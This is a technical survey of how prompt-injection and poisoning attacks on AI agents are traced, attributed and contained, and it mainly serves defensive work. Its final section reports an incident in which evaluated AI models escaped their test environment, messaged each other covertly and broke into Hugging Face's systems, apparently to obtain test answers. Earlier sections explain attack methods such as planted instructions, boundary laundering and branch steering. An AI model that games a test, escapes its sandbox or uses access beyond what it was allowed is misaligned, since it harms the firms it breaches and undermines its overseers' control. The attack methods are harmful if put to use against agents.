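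In many combinations of attack, protocol and model, the attack got past the first agent at least 90% of the time. It then affected the outcome in 7.1% to 100% of those cases, depending on the combination. On the protocol ANP, agents nearly always accepted messages from a participant with no authority over the matter, but later agents usually checked before acting. Misdirected messages succeeded less often on ANP, 57–67% of the time, but over 92% of those successes did damage. A firm that measured only how often each attack got past the first agent would therefore defend against the less damaging one.

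### Measuring which text caused the action

If the bank has kept everything that was in the agent's prompt, it can test which part led to the payment. *ContextCite* (2024) calls this task context attribution. It starts from the probability that the model would produce the same response from a given context. The simplest test, leave-one-out, removes one text at a time:

score of text i = p(response | all texts) − p(response | all texts except i)

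Other methods test each text alone or calculate its Shapley value, which is the average increase in probability from adding the text, across every order in which the texts could be added. Suppose the prompt contains two planted texts, and the probability of the payment is 0.9 when the attack works and 0 when it doesn't.

| Case | Leave-one-out score for each text | Score alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
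| Either text is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| The attack needs both | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

Leave-one-out fails when an attacker plants copies, much as unlearning does when two data owners hold the same poisoned data. Shapley values handle both cases, but 100 texts have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so investigators can only sample them. *ContextCite* also samples, by removing random sets of texts. It records how the probability changes and fits a linear formula that gives each text a weight.

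*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by searching in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group and keeps the best five. It then splits each of those in half and repeats the process until each group holds one text. In a well-known mistake, Google's AI search summaries recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and *TracLLM* traced the advice to a joke on Reddit. No attacker was involved, but the summary had left out who wrote the advice and that it was a joke.

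*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the repeated runs by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another. AttnTrace averages the five highest weights in each text, since most of the others are noise. Several texts planted for the same purpose split the attention among them, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each with 40% of the texts, and averages the results.

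The AttnTrace paper compares the methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each method picked five texts, and the table gives its precision and recall in finding the malicious ones.

| Method | Planted instructions: precision / recall | Seconds | Planted false facts: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 1 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 2 |
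| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley, by sampling | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 22 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 9 |

TracLLM was more accurate than ContextCite in these tests but hardly faster. Testing each text alone did about as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, which suggests that most of these attacks were easy to trace. When the researchers split an attack across two texts that worked only together, TracLLM and AttnTrace each found at least 91% of the malicious texts. Asking the model to cite its source did worse on planted instructions than every other method except leave-one-out, and an attacker can also plant text that makes the model cite the wrong source.

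The bank doesn't need access to the original model's internals. For answers written by GPT-5, the researchers ran AttnTrace on a small open model and still found 92% of the planted texts. Removing the five top-ranked texts cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero.

The team also tried AttnTrace on a real case. The newspaper Nikkei had found papers from researchers at 14 universities that contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive. Some of the instructions were in white or tiny text that a human reader would miss. The team had GPT-4o-mini review one such paper, and the review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace then took 36 seconds to search 18,350 words of text, and it ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. In this case, finding the passage nearly settled who was responsible, because the paper named its authors.

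The bank's case is harder because the contract wasn't in the final prompt. One attribution test would link the payment to the bank's request, and three more would be needed to link the request to the memory note, the note to the summary, and the summary to the contract. If each test were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right about 81% of the time. Each test also needs the full prompt from its step, and the payment company holds only one of the four prompts.

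A high score doesn't prove wrongdoing either. If an employee asks the agent to pay an honest invoice, removing the invoice also stops the payment. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore tests whether the user's request or outside text was the main reason for a tool call. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses leave-one-out while the agent is running to decide when to apply a defence. But *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that such signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. The bank also needs labels and signed delegation to know what each author was entitled to decide.

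### Poisoned entries in a document store

Many systems answer questions by searching a large store of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. An attacker can write entries that match a particular question and lead the model to give the answer the attacker wants. In the tests of planted false facts, the attacker added five entries for each of 100 questions. One store held 2.7 million entries, so about one in 5,400 was malicious.

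Context attribution examines only the texts the search returned. After the bank deletes those, others from the same attacker may move up and take their place. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which deals with this by repeating the search:

1. Someone reports a question and the wrong answer it produced.
2. The system retrieves the texts most relevant to the question and identifies the ones responsible for that answer.
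3. It sets those aside and searches again.
4. It stops when none of the top results looks poisoned.

The number of texts to check for one question therefore depends mainly on how many the attacker planted and hardly at all on the size of the store. The procedure can't find texts aimed at questions that nobody has reported.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) later introduced RAGOrigin, which also assigns responsibility for poisoned entries in retrieval systems. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), finds the responsible passage and then narrows it down to a span of characters, without access to the model's internals. That would help the bank, whose contract was genuine except for one added malicious sentence. Deleting the whole contract would destroy evidence and a document the bank needs.

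### Finding the responsible agent in a log

When several agents have worked on a task, an investigator may find the step that made a payment in their log, but that step may only have carried out an earlier decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund because of text planted in a message. It proposes changing a step, running the task again and seeing whether the outcome changes.

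Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests how well models can find this error. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the benchmark contains 184 logs of failed tasks, and human experts settled the right answers over several rounds of discussion.

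According to *Causal Agent Replay*, the best accuracy at identifying the step that caused a failure is about 14%. That is well above chance, since a random guess in a log of 50 steps would be right 2% of the time. But an investigator who trusted the answer would usually blame the wrong step. Developers have since trained models for this task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one, AgenTracer, that learned from about 2,500 labelled failures.

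*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports accuracy with answers a few steps off counted as correct. Such an answer may be good enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but it is less acceptable when several companies are involved, because the next step may belong to a different firm.

People also find the task hard, and they don't always agree on the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 logs that allows for several expert views of the same failure. Who&When Pro's creators avoided this disagreement by making failures with known causes. According to *ReCast* (2026), they added one error to a successful run and kept the result only if the task then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution methods on both.

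The task in all these benchmarks is to identify the agent that made a mistake. In the bank's case, the decisive error might be the summary that turned the supplier's claim into a fact. Correcting the summary would have prevented the payment, but the person who wrote the supplier's claim isn't one of the agents in the log.

Better records may help more than better models. Liu and colleagues gave the same model two sets of records from the same harmful runs and asked which agent was responsible. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.7% with only the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with added records linking each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next. On ANP, the score rose from zero to 93.9%, because the original logs recorded identities and connections but not which agent had relied on which message. The researchers could record all of these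 links because they ran every agent, whereas the bank and the payment company would each have only some of them.

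## Labels, agent identities and logs that carry an instruction's origin

No single firm sees the whole path from the supplier's contract to the payment, so a record of the planted sentence's origin has to accompany it. Software around the model can label every piece of text with its origin and update the label at each step. Security engineers call this information-flow control, and they used it in ordinary programs for decades before anyone applied it to agents.

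### How labels follow a payment request

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic scheme with two levels, trusted and untrusted. When an agent combines several values, the result takes the lowest level among them, so a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted one is untrusted. A finer scheme lists everyone who could have written a text, and combining two texts merges their lists. Labels can also list who may read a text, and when two texts are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. If the bank and the supplier may read the contract, and the bank and a customer may read an account record, only the bank may read a note that draws on both.

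A rule then determines which actions low-trust values may affect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that suits the bank, under which the agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount depends on untrusted data.

| Step | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice | The request | Trusted; written by the employee |
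| The agent reads the invoice | An amount of £8,400 | Untrusted; written by the supplier |
| The agent looks up its memory note | The new account number | Untrusted; written by the supplier, because the note came from a summary of the contract |
| The agent prepares the payment | Recipient and amount | Untrusted; written by the employee and the supplier |
| The agent tries to send it | | The software blocks the payment |

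The rule works without anyone having to recognise the planted sentence as malicious, but it also blocks every honest payment, because the amount always comes from the supplier's invoice. The bank needs a way to raise a value's trust level, which engineers call endorsement. Its software could endorse the account number if it matches the bank's own supplier register, and the amount if it matches a purchase order. The planted account number would fail the first check.

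The scheme also depends on the initial labels being right. CaMeL, one of the two best-known systems, treats the user's request as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that attackers can introduce a harmful request through the user, for instance by phishing.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and returns values such as an address. Willison proposed this split in 2023, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) recounts a flaw that CaMeL's developers found in it. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes, someone who edits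 the notes can't add a step to the program but can replace Bob's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a rule before each tool call.

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the last result. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores the text and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass that variable to another tool without reading the text. If the next step depends on what the text says, the model can send a question about it to a separate model that has no tools. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, so an attacker can influence only one bit and can't pass an instruction through the answer.

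AgentDojo, a common benchmark for both systems, simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and plants instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. By their own count, an ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions, and none succeeded once the software enforced the rules. This is how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
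|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four columns, FIDES completed 50% of tasks and the undefended agent 84%. Some of that loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. The perfect security score slightly overstates the protection, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, and a real bank has no list of the fields attackers will use.

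Published results differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable, and Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, though the reference they give leads to a different paper. Two re-tests found no successful attacks but far fewer completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, it completed about 30%, less than half the undefended rate. CaMeL's rules account for part of the reduction. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved its completion rate on the banking tasks.

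Better models probably reduce the loss in task completion, since CaMeL's privileged model must write a working program before seeing any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some loss will remain even with perfect models, because a plan fixed in advance can't add a step when something unexpected requires one.

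### How labels get lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both treated the instruction as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

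They call this boundary laundering. They proved that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately leaves any such hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one untrusted source open to the attack. Boundary laundering also happens to the contract sentence when the bank's agent writes to the payment company's agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that may not depend on anything a tool returned and a set of named values that keep their labels and that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. Across five models with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% offers little reassurance because the planted instructions came from a benchmark that is older than the attack. On the maintenance tasks, the extra protection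 lowered completion by another 3.2 points.

Other 2026 systems fix different weaknesses. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on stored values from one request to the next, so the bank's memory note would still be untrusted weeks later. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs, which catches a plan that pays before asking for approval. If the check fails, the model receives the offending sequence of steps and can repair the plan. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent use tools freely until it reads something untrusted, then restricts it.

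An attacker can also exploit choices that the plan already contains. Suppose the program skips approval if the contract exempts the supplier. The planted sentence can determine which branch the program takes, even though it can't add a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and finds that it works against agents that operate a computer through its screen, even with extra defences. The adapted CaMeL design kept up to 57% of those agents' performance.

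CaMeL's interpreter can mislabel such choices because, as Garby and colleagues point out, it updates a value's label only on the branch the program takes. For example, a program might set "approval needed" to "no", then change it to "yes" unless the contract contains an exemption. If an attacker has planted an exemption, the change never runs, and "no" keeps its trusted label even though the attacker determined the outcome. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. Garby and colleagues wrote their own agent language and used the proof checker Lean to verify that labels move through it correctly, with endorsement as the explicit exception. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. The proof doesn't cover whether the bank labelled its sources correctly.

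Costa and colleagues deliberately left this kind of influence out of FIDES because they thought blocking it would forbid too much. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES caught 17 of 40 cases in which untrusted text had affected an action only by influencing a decision. It raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where nothing untrusted had reached the action. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, caught 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm in the 140. But it was wrong about all 14 cases where several sources merely covered the same topic, while FIDES was wrong about nine.

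### Why almost everything ends up untrusted

Trust levels only go down unless something raises them, which leads to label creep. If an agent reads ten texts for a task and each has a 10% chance of being untrusted, its conversation has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of still being trusted at the end. After 30 texts, the chance is 4%. An agent with a permanent memory will eventually become untrusted, and from then on the rules block nearly everything useful it could do.

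Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this spread with secrecy labels, which behave in the same way. They generated tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up with the sensitive label in different layouts of agents. Routing everything through a central agent was the worst of the standard layouts, because that agent picks up every label. Direct links between agents helped, and so did adding agents and giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but even the ideal layout for each task couldn't stop the spread. Direct links also become harder to monitor as agents are added, since five fully connected agents have 10 links and 20 have 190.

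So the system needs a way to remove labels or to avoid adding them unnecessarily. FIDES avoids adding them by hiding untrusted text from the model. Another approach is to work out which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way on one small model, and missed a real influence in 3.9% of test episodes. That error rate is fine for an investigator looking for leads but harder to accept for software that approves payments, since attackers can keep trying until they find a case the software misses. Costa and colleagues describe a more careful version of this approach, in which the model writes its answer again from the influential texts alone.

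*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using graded labels to record how much information an output carries from each source, and having people approve exceptions. Approval works only if people read what they approve, and Willison worries that users who see constant requests will say yes to all of them. Tallam and Miller would reserve the full checks for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets only an explicit release rule clear a label, never a model's explanation of why the text is harmless. This restriction seems right for payments, and a check against the supplier register is a good release rule because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement or an employee's attention.

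### Signed permission from person to agent

Labels describe text. The payment company also needs to know who is asking for the payment and on whose behalf. A signed chain of permissions could work as follows:

1. The employee signs a permission for the bank's agent to pay this supplier's invoice, up to £10,000, before Friday.
2. The bank's agent signs a narrower permission for the payment company's agent, with the exact amount and account number, and attaches the employee's.
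3. The payment company's software checks both signatures and expiry dates, and checks that the second permission grants nothing the first didn't.
4. The payment company's agent pays, and the company keeps both permissions.

The protection this gives depends on what the employee signed. If the first permission specifies the supplier's registered account, a request to pay a different account fails at step 3. If it specifies only the supplier and a limit, a request with the attacker's account number passes with every signature valid.

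Each signature needs a key that belongs to a known agent, and standards exist for linking keys to agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity. They also describe decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that lets an agent prove its identity without a central registry, which is useful when two firms don't share one.

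Standards for delegation are less advanced. Under Agent2Agent, the protocol that the bank's agent may use to reach the payment company's, each agent's card specifies how callers must authenticate. But in April 2026 Kurtz and Krawiecka found that delegations made through the protocol lacked cryptographically verifiable accountability. They describe a model, ARIA, that would record every delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, began a project on agent identity and authorisation in 2026, and Kurtz and Krawiecka expect standards to follow. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a framework in February 2026 that gives agents more autonomy in four stages as they prove trustworthy.

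Limits on delegation have to work even after an agent has been fooled. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this by inserting the malicious tool call directly, so the outcome depends mainly on the software outside the model.

### The sender and the author

Even a complete chain of signatures proves only who sent each message and what they were allowed to ask for. The bank's agent did send the payment request, but the account number in it came from whoever added the sentence to the contract.

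Proving authorship is harder. Mail servers can authenticate the address that the contract came from, which ties it to the supplier's mail domain, but this doesn't show whether an employee or an intruder in the mailbox wrote the sentence. The supplier could sign the contract itself, but the signature wouldn't cover a summary of it. From the summary onward, the payment company would have to rely on the bank's label, which identifies the signed contract as the source. Anyone with the supplier's public key can check the signature, but the label's accuracy depends on the bank's software.

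A well-designed payment request would therefore carry both kinds of evidence. The bank's agent would sign the whole request and state that the amount came from the invoice, that the account number came from the contract, and that no person had approved either. The payment company could then hold the payment because of the account number, even though the sender is genuine.

### Logs that reveal tampering

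Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches its contents, and recomputing that hash creates a mismatch at entry 41. An auditor can recompute the whole chain and find the first mismatch.

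A hash chain on its own can't confirm that nobody has altered the log or cut it short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does. Whoever controls the file can edit entry 40 and recompute every hash after it. They can also delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes. If the bank regularly sends its newest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, it can't secretly change or delete the entries that hash covers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest this for stronger versions, along with signatures, but neither would reveal an entry that was false when the bank wrote it.

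They released a small Python library that implements part of the design. It records training runs, evaluations and dataset versions, logs hashes of the requests and answers that pass through a deployed model, and has a command for people to enter approvals and exceptions. It writes everything to one hash-chained file and includes a function to verify the chain. The paper illustrates the design with two invented cases, one of them a bank's mortgage assistant, and leaves field tests to later research.

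Recording requests and answers isn't enough to trace an agent's payment. Ojewale and colleagues also want organisations to keep versions of prompts, document indexes, tool definitions and safety settings. Organisations should keep even more records if the agent has a memory.

| What to record | What it would settle in the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model to use when testing what caused the payment |
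| Version of the bank's standing prompt | Whether the bank's own rules allowed payment without approval |
| Version and hash of each passage the agent read, with a stored copy | What the contract said that day, even if someone has since replaced it |
| Tool descriptions as they arrived | Whether another company's tool had planted an instruction |
| For each memory note, the texts and request it came from | The link from the payment to the contract |
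| Approvals, with names and limits | Whether anyone had authorised the new account |

Logs at different firms can be connected if the first agent creates a random identifier for the task and sends it with every request, and each firm records it. Web companies already trace slow requests through their own services this way. The identifier alone would not be enough here, because the agent read the contract in one task and made the payment in another, weeks later. The memory note has to store the earlier identifier, or the payment can be traced back only as far as the note.

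### When the next firm ignores the label

If the payment company's software doesn't understand the bank's labels, it will probably discard them and pass the plain text to its agent. The agent then treats the account number as part of the bank's instruction. The payment company could treat every unlabelled request as untrusted, but this would stop most of its business as long as few customers send labels. The bank should therefore apply its own rules before it sends the request, because it can't be sure that anyone will enforce them afterwards.

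Two firms may use different labels. Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme has four levels of trust, while *SafeFlow* uses seven labels for risks such as access to passwords and sending data outside. If a label has no exact equivalent, the receiver has to choose a stricter one, which adds to label creep. The receiver also has no way to check whether a sender has carelessly or dishonestly set a label to "trusted".

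A missing log does less damage than a missing label, because the payment can still go through safely. If the payment company doesn't record the shared identifier, the bank's trail stops at the request it sent. The bank can keep a copy of that request and ask for a signed receipt, which would prove what the payment company received but not what its agent did next.

### Privacy and selective disclosure

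Firms have good reasons not to share their logs with one another. The bank's prompts contain customers' details, the supplier's contract contains prices, and a complete record of what employees ask an agent can be used to monitor them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing descriptions of events instead of raw text where possible, and recording who reads the log.

The wider proposal includes signed pointers for tracing between firms, though they aren't among the library's listed components. The bank would publish the location and number of a log entry with a few harmless details, such as a model version or a file's hash. An auditor could then confirm that two firms' records refer to the same event without seeing the records' contents.

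A plain hash can reveal the value it is meant to hide. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute and find the one that matches. The bank should add a long random number to each field before hashing it. It can then sign the list of hashes and later reveal one field with its random number, and anyone can check the pair against the list. In a dispute, the bank could show the payment company that the account number came from the supplier's contract while keeping the prices hidden.

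With this method available, confidentiality is a good reason to withhold raw logs but a weak one for refusing to share identifiers and salted hashes. The log's owner stays in control, however, and can decline to reveal the one field that would incriminate it, or delete the text and keep only a hash that nobody can interpret. The law may even require deletion if the text contains personal data. An investigator who holds the signed list can at least show that a record existed and name the firm that had it.

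## Investigations that had to cross company lines

The labels, signed permissions and shared identifiers that could connect one firm's records to another's are mostly still proposals, so investigators in 2026 had to work with whatever evidence they could find. In July, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. As far as anyone knows, nobody had planted the behaviour, so it doesn't count as malicious influence, but the two companies still had to trace it back across company lines.

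### How two companies found they had the same incident

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but does not identify the model that powered it. The company could not tell whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

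OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives that date, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On either date, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, as Fortune (2026) also reports.

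On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff linked it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, but they had no reason to link it to Hugging Face. Their investigation led them to an account that OpenAI's agents had been using to store files at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its report. OpenAI set up a process to preserve and remove the files, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files.

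OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also said it had found the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Delangue praised OpenAI's collaboration.

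OpenAI's report says that the matching credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable, because the agents had found some of their credentials already exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The hostname and the account made coincidence much less likely. No single company held all of this evidence:

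| Evidence | Who held it | What it showed by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | What the agents did there |
| The agents' logs on an outside machine | A customer of the cloud company Modal, until Hugging Face recovered some of them | Which commands the agents had run, but not who operated them |
| Files in the Organization 1 account | Organization 1, until OpenAI preserved them | That OpenAI's agents had Hugging Face credentials |
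| The list of credentials that Hugging Face had replaced | Hugging Face | Which credentials the intruder had taken |
| The hostname of OpenAI's server | Hugging Face, in its evidence; OpenAI, as the server's owner | A connection to OpenAI |
| Records of the evaluation | OpenAI | Which models were involved and what task they had |

If OpenAI hadn't investigated, Hugging Face would still have known a great deal about what the agents did. But it wouldn't have known that the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, or had OpenAI's records of how the agents had worked together. It might also have suspected the wrong people, because the Organization 1 account and the outside machine both led first to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The account belonged to a user whose credential had leaked onto the internet, and the machine belonged to someone whose application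 the agents had broken into.

Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI itself. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed it before 20 July, or would have recognised it as OpenAI's. Even if it had, Hugging Face could only have asked OpenAI to check. A wrong guess in the meantime could have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

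### Thousands of recorded actions and no name

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. The summary Schneier quotes covers about 17,600 actions from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, or around 160 an hour. This count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

Much of the reconstruction relied on logs from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine they had been working from on Modal's platform. It then matched those logs to records from its own servers. The logs were available partly by luck, because the agents had full control of their part of that machine and could have deleted them, and even a tamper-evident log can't restore deleted entries. The matching also helped check whether the logs had been altered, since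 an altered command would probably not have matched the server records.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events when it published its first disclosure, but they didn't identify the operator. Server logs show what arrived and from which address, but these addresses belonged to other people's machines and accounts, and the commands carried no reliable mark of the model that had written them. More entries of the same kind would have filled in the timeline without helping to identify the operator. That required finding the same credential, hostname or account in another company's records.

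Hugging Face first tried to run the analysis on leading models that companies offer over the internet, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked its requests. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It reports that its AI-driven analysis took hours, where such work usually takes days. Using its own machines also kept the credentials in the attack records inside the company.

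According to The Record, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face hadn't turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI's later report suggests that the company would at least have found the stolen credentials, because its investigation began with its own alert. But OpenAI might have taken longer to learn how they fitted into the attack, since that depended on what Hugging Face already knew.

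OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but that helps only one company. Hugging Face advises everyone else to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. This seems sensible for a firm that can afford the hardware, and a smaller firm could try to arrange special access in advance.

### Why OpenAI looked

The 19 July alert went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, not Hugging Face. OpenAI says those systems played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The last action Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July. If the agents had stopped then, the alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have had no reason to examine the Organization 1 account.

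OpenAI had also seen earlier signals, and it concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the software server, so they took it offline and added protections. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day.

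All of those signals were inside one company, so the boundary between firms can't explain why nobody acted on them. OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were. Shared credentials probably also made individual agents harder to identify. Until early July, many runs used the same credential for the software server, so nobody could tell from the credential alone which run had made a request.

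Most of what is public about OpenAI's search comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, but the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process. It covered only the period up to 13 July, before either company knew what had happened. METR took no payment for the review, though it used roughly $400,000 in free credits for running the models. The account of 20 July is still fairly credible, because it doesn't flatter OpenAI and because Hugging Face could contradict it.

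A legal duty to report incidents might have brought the evidence together sooner, but only once OpenAI knew that it had something to report.

### LiteLLM: finding everyone who installed a bad release

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 called for forward tracing. LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, an attacker published version 1.82.7 on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software. It contained code to steal passwords and keys. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

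People can install from PyPI without an account, so the maintainers couldn't write to everyone affected. Instead, they published what users needed to check for themselves. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people were at risk if they installed or upgraded the software through PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day without specifying a version. That window is eight times as long as the 40 minutes the packages were live. The team and PyPI had deleted the packages by the end of it, so the maintainers presumably chose the longer window to be safe.

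They could also rule out large groups of users. The official Docker image, a ready-made package with everything needed to run LiteLLM, uses exact versions of its components, so it never included the bad ones. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were also safe, as were people who installed from the source code on GitHub, which the attacker hadn't changed.

To check older releases, the maintainers downloaded the published files, computed their hashes, searched them for signs of the attack and compared them with the matching source code. They found no sign of compromise in the last 20 versions, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. A model's weights cannot be checked against its training data in this way.

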